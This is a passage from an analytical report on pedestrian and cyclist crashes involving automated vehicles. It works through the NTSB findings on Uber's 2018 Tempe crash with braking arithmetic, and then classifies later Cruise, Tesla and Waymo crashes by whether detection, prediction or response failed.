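| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | None |
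| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
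| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Radar detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked something at her position until the crash. But until 1.5 seconds before impact, it forecast that this object would stay out of the car's way, so the later steps had no hazard to respond to. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether it had found an object at her position.

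### What is known about the classifier

The software's labels kept changing, and none was "pedestrian". The changes resemble the frame-to-frame instability common in learned detectors, and a learned classifier probably caused them, but the NTSB discloses very little about how Uber built the classifier. The software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras, prioritising some sensors' tracking over others' and giving more weight to recent observations. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The NTSB mentions machine learning only in a general remark about how developers work, and does not describe the training data, the type of network or the confidence attached to each label.

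Uber may have trained its network on too few pictures of people pushing bicycles at night, but the report contains no evidence either way. The ranking scheme could also have contributed, for example by switching between two sensors that disagreed. Where the report attributes a label in the log to a sensor, that sensor is radar or lidar. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the recording suggests.

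The IEEE Spectrum article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives a simpler explanation, that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB report can be read that way, but according to the report's analysis, the system could identify pedestrians and failed only to predict that they might cross elsewhere. The difference matters to an assessor because being unable to apply the label is a perception fault, while applying it and then predicting the wrong movement is a fault in the forecasting rules. Uber's system certainly had the forecasting fault, but why it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian remains unexplained.

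### How a wrong label became a wrong forecast

A wrong label did not have to lead to a fatal crash. A car can avoid people crossing the road with prams, wheelchairs or shopping trolleys without identifying them, as long as it can predict their path. Uber's software measured Herzberg's position, but three rules stopped it from working out where she was going.

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Each time the label switched between "vehicle" and "other", the forecasting step treated Herzberg as a newly detected object, with no past positions for calculating her speed.

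By a rough estimate, the information this rule discarded was enough to predict when Herzberg would enter the car's lane. When radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. By 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away, she had just entered the left through lane, which begins about 6 metres from the kerb on the report's road measurements. She had therefore walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that speed she would cross it in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. The log shows her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds, so a forecast that she would keep walking would have been almost exactly right.

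A second rule dealt with objects labelled "other". The software did not assign them a goal, or likely destination, and treated them as stationary. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path. An engineer may have had bins and road signs in mind, but the rule also covered anything the classifier could not identify, including a person. It therefore made the car less careful around unidentified objects, when it should have been more careful.

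The third rule set goals for objects that had a label. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of using it, but gave pedestrians elsewhere no explicit goal. It might still predict from a person's measured speed that she would cross the road, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, which it did not do for Herzberg.

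The NTSB attributes much of the failure to the lost history, but judging by the log, the assumption that a bicycle in a lane follows the lane seems to have been at least as harmful. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", which was fairly reasonable for a woman with a bicycle, and the software had a history to work with. Herzberg walked nearly two metres across the lane in that second, but the software still predicted that she would travel along it, next to the car.

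At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "other". Herzberg was by then partly in the car's lane, so the software treated her as an obstacle, but as a stationary one. It planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer follow that plan.

All three rules were hand-written, which makes it harder to blame the crash on machine learning. It is unclear whether a better classifier would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB says only that the software "might" have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. A reviewer could also have found the faults in these rules on paper, by asking what happens to a track when its label changes and what the software predicts a pedestrian in the middle of a block will do.

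### The braking sum

Uber limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed. At the maximum jerk, the car needed 7/5, or 1.4 seconds, to reach full permitted braking.

The following arithmetic is simplified. It assumes that the car travels at a steady 20 metres per second until it brakes, that the brakes respond to the software without delay, and that the car must stop completely before reaching Herzberg's path. While the braking builds up, the car covers

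20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.7 metres

and slows to

20 − 5 × 1.4²/2 = 15.1 metres per second

From there, at full permitted braking, it needs another

15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 metres

The total is 42 metres, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking about that long before impact to stop in time within its limits. If it could have applied the full 7 metres per second squared at once, it would have needed 20²/14, or 28.6 metres, and could have started braking as late as 1.4 seconds before impact. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late in either case.

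These figures show that the forecast that mattered most came 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

The calculation assumes that the car had to stop completely, although slowing early enough might have given Herzberg time to walk out of its way. It also leaves out the gentle slowing that had already begun. Neither point changes the conclusion that the jerk limit substantially lengthened the stopping distance. It added 13 metres, so braking had to begin 0.7 seconds earlier.

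### One second of deliberate inaction

When the software recognised the emergency, it followed another rule, which Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision would take braking that was harder or built up faster than the limits allowed, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the collision was avoidable within the limits after that second, the software braked as hard as they permitted. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

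The conditions for hard braking were nearly impossible to meet. The one-second wait began only when the car could no longer avoid a crash within the limits, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second gets 20 metres closer in that time. Unless the hazard moves away, the car then needs to brake even harder. So once this rule took effect, the car would not brake hard for someone who stayed in its path, though it might for someone who had almost got clear.

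Uber told investigators that it was worried about extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle ran into the test car. Investigators did not connect those collisions with false alarms, but the record gave Uber reason to be wary of sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the pause with not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, when there were so few other safeguards if the system made an error.

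The same simplified arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much earlier or faster braking would have slowed the car. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 16 metres per second instead of 20. With a jerk limit of 20, which Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 11. Impact energy depends on the square of the speed, so these impacts would have had roughly 63% and 28% of the original energy. Starting to brake 0.2 seconds before impact would have made almost no difference under either limit. The pause and the slow build-up of braking both made the impact much worse, and removing only one of them would not have helped much.

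Uber was relying on the operator to act during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. IEEE Spectrum reports that the alert sounded as the suppression started, but the NTSB's timeline places it a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. In the narrow sense, the fault lay in a rule that an engineer wrote. But management must decide how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the rule made sense only if management had good grounds to believe that the operator would be watching.

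### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

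An earlier explanation of why Uber disabled Volvo's braking still circulates. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), written when only preliminary findings were available, reports that Uber did so to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That reason fits action suppression better than it fits the final account of the Volvo system. The article also puts recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact, which the final report corrected to 1.2.

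Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded in 20 versions of the crossing, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk past in 17 of the versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

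These results come from the system's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is a favourable assumption for a dark road. City Safety was also near its limits, since Volvo rated its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the braking would have started. Independent tests provide some support, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The European New Car Assessment Programme found that another Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. It therefore seems likely that the factory system would at least have made the collision much less severe, though 17 in 20 is probably optimistic.

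City Safety's advantage was that it detected pedestrians separately and had its own access to the brakes. This does not show that fixed rules are better than learned detection, because the NTSB does not explain how City Safety recognised pedestrians, and the system may well have used a learned component of its own. Switching it off was an engineering decision made for real technical reasons, but the organisation was at fault for not replacing it with something equally capable.

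### The operator

With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking held back, the operator was the last protection. She had spent much of the drive looking at her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, and according to records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact, when radar had not yet detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds.

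The operator told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet used to report events to Uber, but its log shows that she did not touch it at that time.

Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. In a test with the same car at the same hour, a police officer could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. But the crash car was coming out of a gentle bend, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane, so investigators allowed that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact.

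Their estimate is probably too cautious. They calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with the full grip of the road, a deceleration of 0.92 g or about 9 metres per second squared, and they appear to have subtracted those 2.1 seconds from the time available. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so a driver who braked fully about 1.1 seconds before impact could in principle have stopped in time. Allowing for a slower press of the pedal, an attentive driver had about 3 seconds to react, even if she saw nothing until the end of the bend.

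The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had deliberately broken Uber's rule against using a phone at the wheel. But she had also completed a three-week training programme, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators linked her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a system that rarely fails. They thought such inattention was typical. If so, a company that relies mainly on an attentive operator for protection in an emergency has to check that the operator stays attentive.

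### What Uber had known and not acted on

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. That September and October, after fitting the tablet, the company gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that the tablet had made note-taking easy enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The operator in the Tempe crash began her training as a note-taker and switched to driving alone that October.

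The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to do her job. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who might have spotted Herzberg or told her to put the phone down. A colleague in the next seat is well placed to notice the small failures that Weick and Sutcliffe want organisations to track.

Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had 254 operators in Tempe, and even occasional checks had shown that phone use was a recurring problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash, although an hour of footage like that from her final trip would have been enough to reveal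 her phone use.

The company's treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks is even harder to defend. Uber's trainers taught operators to expect jaywalkers and rehearsed encounters using motorised dummies, and operators said they met jaywalkers routinely. One part of the company was therefore training people for a hazard that another part had left out of the software. Noticing this would have required someone whose job was to check which known hazards the software could not handle and what protected people from them.

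Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The group had a drug-testing policy but had never tested this operator, even after the crash. The NTSB listed weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

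The NTSB counted Arizona's insufficient oversight as a further contributing factor. The state did not require a company with an operator in the car to apply for permission or describe its safeguards. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed nearly every rule in the chain from detection to braking. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit, the simplified stopping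 distance at 20 metres per second falls from 42 metres to 32, and the latest moment to brake moves from 2.1 seconds before impact to 1.6.

Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. To do this, it moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority in controlling the brakes. These technical obstacles were real, but engineers overcame them within nine months once the company decided the work was worth doing.

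Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that the sensors had collected enough information to save her. It gives little evidence of which repair mattered because, as the NTSB notes, that version contained other changes as well. The new version also classified her correctly, so the classifier or the way the software combined sensor data must have improved. The replay is also a weak test because Uber had spent six months studying the crash. A better test would use crossings that the developers had not seen.

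The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. This is encouraging, but the car was travelling at 25 mph, whereas the earlier system, which included the pause, drove at 45 mph. At lower speeds, a system has more time to check whether a hazard is real, so the result would have to hold at 45 mph to show that the pause had been unnecessary.

Uber changed its organisation more than its software. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The NTSB thought these changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but said only that they began to address the problems. Uber expected its full safety management system to take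 four to five years. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* later reported that Uber's cars were back on the road in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto.

No rule required other developers to apply the lessons of the crash. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment, and that it evaluate those assessments. Submitting one was voluntary at the time. The NTSB also asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. When the report came out, twenty months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and another company could still test there with one operator, as Uber had.

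## Sorting later pedestrian and cyclist crashes by what went wrong

The NTSB published enough of Uber's log for outsiders to follow the Tempe crash step by step. The public record for later crashes is usually less detailed, and may be a company statement, a regulator's two-page summary, or a redacted consultant's report. Companies have an interest in how such crashes look, so an assessor should keep their accounts separate from official findings. Sorting the crashes by what went wrong also shows which facts are still missing.

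### Five moments to look for

Every collision of this kind has a deadline, the last moment at which braking would have prevented it. Call it B. The assessor then looks for four other moments in the record:

- V, when the person comes into view of a working sensor
- D, when the software reports something at that position
- F, when it forecasts that the person and the car will meet
- R, when it begins a suitable response

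They normally occur in that order, and the car avoids the collision if R comes no later than B. A crash's type of failure depends on which of the four was the first to come too late.

| First moment to fall after B | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| V | Detected late because hidden |
| D, or D never comes | Never detected, or detected late in plain view |
| F | Detected but mislabelled or badly predicted |
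| R | Detected but answered wrongly |

Only a late or absent D is strictly a detection error, meaning that a working sensor had the person in view but the software did not report them in time. In Tempe, D came 5.6 seconds before impact, B about 2.1 seconds and F only 1.2 seconds, so the crash belongs with the bad predictions.

Glare, fog or dirt can degrade the sensors and delay or prevent V, even when nothing stands between the car and the person. The assessor has to ask separately whether the system detected the problem, because a system that does can slow down or warn its driver, while one that does not will carry on as if its sensors were working normally.

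Whether a crash belongs in B depends on the car's speed, so "hidden until too late" is partly a judgement about how the car was driving. A car that needs 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs about 7.5 metres from 30 km/h. If a child steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead, the car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time but at 50 km/h it hits her, even if it detects her at the same instant in both cases.

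### Cruise, October 2023: a pedestrian thrown into the lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road.

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of Exponent's report has many passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merges the two timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

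The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Both moved off when it turned green, and the pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds before the taxi hit her | Event | Taxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| 5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| 4.7 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15.0 |
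| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| 0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| 0.41 | The software predicts a collision | |
| 0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if the software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact (B). The software had detected her more than half a minute earlier, labelled her correctly and tracked her across the road, so D was early enough. F came 0.37 seconds too late, which makes the first impact a case of bad prediction.

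A detection problem may have added to the delay. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software began to lose track of her and then recognised her only now and then. By the end, it was reacting to an unidentified patch of occupied road. The braking order came about half a second after she landed in the lane, and the public version of the report does not show how much of that time was due to the tracking loss.

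The software could have changed its prediction much earlier. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. But it checked those forecasts only for conflicts with the taxi's path, and did not account for what would happen if two other road users hit each other.

Reacting to the Nissan's impact would have required very little braking. The taxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, travelling at 7.9 metres per second. Allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, it had 21 metres left in which to stop, which takes

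7.9²/(2 × 21) = 1.5 metres per second squared

Drivers brake harder than that at traffic lights. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that braking two seconds later would have been enough to avoid it.

Cruise staff described tracking a person through such an event as unrealistic, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about forecasting how she would tumble. Braking whenever a forecast shows a car and a pedestrian converging would also cause constant false alarms in city traffic. But the taxi needed only to slow down once a vehicle beside it had hit someone, without predicting where the person would land. Such collisions are so rare that false alarms would hardly matter. Koopman adds that she could have ended up in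 the taxi's lane in a more ordinary way, by noticing the Nissan and running back to the pavement.

Koopman also criticises the taxi for accelerating from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The learned forecasting model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. Koopman thinks the acceleration may still have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks, although that rule lets a driver take other suitable action instead of slowing down. The extra speed also brought the taxi closer to her. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5.

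Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan's impact gave only 2.9 seconds' warning. However, adding the times this way assumes that a car keeps its full speed while braking, a mistake the NTSB also appears to have made in Tempe. A driver who responded in two seconds would have travelled 16 metres before braking and needed less than five more to stop, about three metres short of her, but one who took three seconds would have hit her. Exponent is right that glare or the pillar beside the windscreen might have kept some drivers from seeing the Nissan's impact at all.

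### Cruise, the same evening: the dragging

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath it. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on for 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. It was following a written procedure for what to do after a collision.

The software detected that the car had hit something. It treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, a more cautious default than Uber's, which assumed that unidentified objects were stationary. To choose a response, it also had to determine where the car had been hit. A frontal collision required an emergency stop, and a side collision required pulling over in the outermost lane, out of the traffic.

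The software located the impact from its latest track of the object. The taxi's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane wrongly, so it set off to find a better place to stop.

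The taxi stopped again only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misclassified as a vehicle fault. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

This was a wrong response, made worse by a detection error in the strict sense. One of the side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent counts the failure to locate her, both at impact and under the taxi, as a contributing cause. It found no hardware failure or software fault, so the components worked as their designers had intended. It also accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

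Besides better detection, another possible remedy was for the taxi to stay where it was after any collision with a possible person until someone had checked around and under it. Remote assistance staff in Arizona could view the taxi's camera feeds and advise it without driving it. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving again. Koopman recommends waiting for them and accepts that this would sometimes leave a car blocking the road. Cruise had faced strong criticism for stranded taxis that held up traffic, which he suggests may have influenced the design.

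All of Cruise's driverless vehicles had the fault. The recall report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers 950 sets of software and estimates that 100% of them were defective. The affected versions dated back to October 2021. By the company's count, its vehicles had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian, and only a collision of that kind could have exposed the fault.

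An assessor who relied on Cruise's first account would not have known there was a dragging to classify. Cruise's communications staff had not yet learned of it when, just after midnight, they drafted a statement for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". By morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Quinn Emanuel found that the company kept giving the media and the public incomplete facts.

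The official findings cover less than the two commissioned reports. San Francisco police found the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but it had interviewed only the company's side.

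### Tesla, November 2023: cameras that could not see

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software hit and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system. It relies entirely on cameras; Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor. Without one, the software cannot distinguish thick fog from an empty road, because the detector finds no people in either.

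NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's initial question was broad, covering whether the system reacts properly to such conditions. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes and narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

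In the crashes it had reviewed, as the document that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Such a late alert is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph (27 metres per second) and the driver takes two seconds to respond, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers

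27 × 2 + 27²/(2 × 7) = 106 metres

before it stops, so the alert has to come about four seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian.

Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA does not say whether the fatal crash is one of the three. In the document that opened the new stage, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system.

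On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Working from raw sensor readings could well preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses, as long as the light has not overwhelmed the sensor. It cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked from reaching the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

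NHTSA was still gathering basic information in July. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 groups of questions, several of which any assessor could reuse. NHTSA asked which low-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how much time passes between a condition coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. It also asked for the number of hits, misses and false alarms for two versions of the function that checks the cameras, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained. The questions imply that this function is itself a learned detector. If so, it could miss an unfamiliar kind of fog just as a pedestrian detector can miss unfamiliar clothing.

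Setting the threshold for such a warning also means weighing misses against false alarms. NHTSA has asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. It has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has not published the document, so it is not yet evidence that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

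In the request, NHTSA then quotes Tesla's publicity, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each claim is accurate. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had stopped the system from working properly.

The fatal crash is provisionally grouped with the degraded-sensor crashes because NHTSA has framed the defect that way. The agency's documents do not include what the software reported at the pedestrian's position. Recorded video could settle the classification. If a person can find the pedestrian in the frames, the cameras had a usable view and the detector missed her. Otherwise, the cameras had no usable view and the system should have detected that. NHTSA comes closest to describing an undetected hazard in a further group of crashes, found in Tesla's answers, in which the software lost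 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that gaps in the company's data had prevented a uniform search for crashes, so the count of nine may be too low.

### Waymo, February 2024: a cyclist behind a truck

On 6 February 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco. The published explanation comes from Waymo, which said that its car had stopped, waited its turn and moved off as a large truck came through the junction from the opposite direction. The cyclist was riding behind the truck and turned left across the car's path. Waymo said that the car braked hard once the cyclist was fully in view but could not stop in time. It described the injuries as minor scratches.

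If that is correct, V came after B and the detector was not at fault. But a helmet or a front wheel usually appears from behind a truck before the whole rider is "fully in view". If part of the cyclist was visible half a second earlier and the software did not report it, the crash was at least partly a detection error. A company statement cannot settle this, but recordings from the car's sensors would show when the first part of the cyclist appeared.

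A careful driver might also have waited for the truck to clear. If the truck was moving at 5 metres per second, waiting one more second at the stop line would have revealed another five metres of road behind it. It is debatable whether a car should always wait that long, because it would move off more slowly at every busy junction. Improving the detector would not settle this, because the question is how the car should respond to a space it cannot see into.

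### Waymo, January 2026: a child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash, which happened within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

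Waymo published its account five days after the crash, saying that its technology "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge" (Education Week, 2026). The car then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports Waymo's claim, based on a peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

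A collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the comparison is fair, the lower speed made a big difference for the child.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.6, 14 mph is 6.3 and 6 mph is 2.7. Assume that the brakes took effect 0.3 seconds after the child appeared and then slowed the car by 8 metres per second squared. The distance between the car and the point of impact when she appeared was then

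7.6 × 0.3 + (7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 8) = 5.4 metres

A driver who covers the same 5.4 metres and hits the child at 14 mph must have been braking for only the last 1.1 metres, so her brakes took effect 0.57 seconds after the child appeared. This is fast for a human, because in the studies that Exponent cites for the Cruise crash, an attentive driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard. A driver that slow would have hit the child at the full 17 mph. Waymo's model therefore seems fair to the human driver on reaction time, and perhaps generous.

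The weak point of the comparison is that it gives the human driver the same approach speed as the taxi. A driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have slowed down before anyone ran out. With an approach speed u and a response time r, the car stops short of the child if

u × r + u²/(2 × 8) ≤ 5.4

| Who is driving | Response time (seconds) | Highest speed at which the car still stops (mph) |
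|---|---|---|
| The taxi | 0.3 | 16 |
| Waymo's model driver | 0.57 | 13 |
| A driver at the fast end of Exponent's range | 1.1 | 9 |

By this estimate, Waymo's model driver would have avoided touching the child if the driver had already slowed to 13 mph. A more typical driver would have had to slow to 9 mph, which is very slow, and many drivers pass schools at more than 17 mph. The taxi could have stopped in time if it had been going 1 mph slower. That figure is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate and the child was moving, but it does not depend much on the assumed braking. A braking car loses its last few miles per hour over a very short distance, so even a slightly lower approach speed could have turned a 6 mph impact into a near miss.

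Waymo's claim and the doubts about it can therefore both be right. The taxi probably reacted faster than a person would have from the same speed, but it may still have been going too fast for the street. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. Federal investigators were already examining how the company's cars pass stopped school buses.

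The NTSB issued preliminary findings in March 2026 but gave no probable cause and said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. The weather was clear, the road dry and the light good, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, so neither fog nor a slippery surface can account for the impact. The NTSB also found that a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. In the Cruise crash, Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company or among its contractors had called them.

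On present evidence, the Santa Monica crash is a case of late detection caused by the child being hidden. If NHTSA finds that the vehicle should have been going slower in those surroundings, the crash would also count as a case of wrong response, since the warning signs were visible well before the child.

### The cases by type

The table lists the two Cruise impacts separately because they had different causes. It includes only the fatal crash of the nine Tesla crashes, because NHTSA's documents don't mention a pedestrian in the other eight.

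| Event | Type | Basis for the classification | Detection error in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
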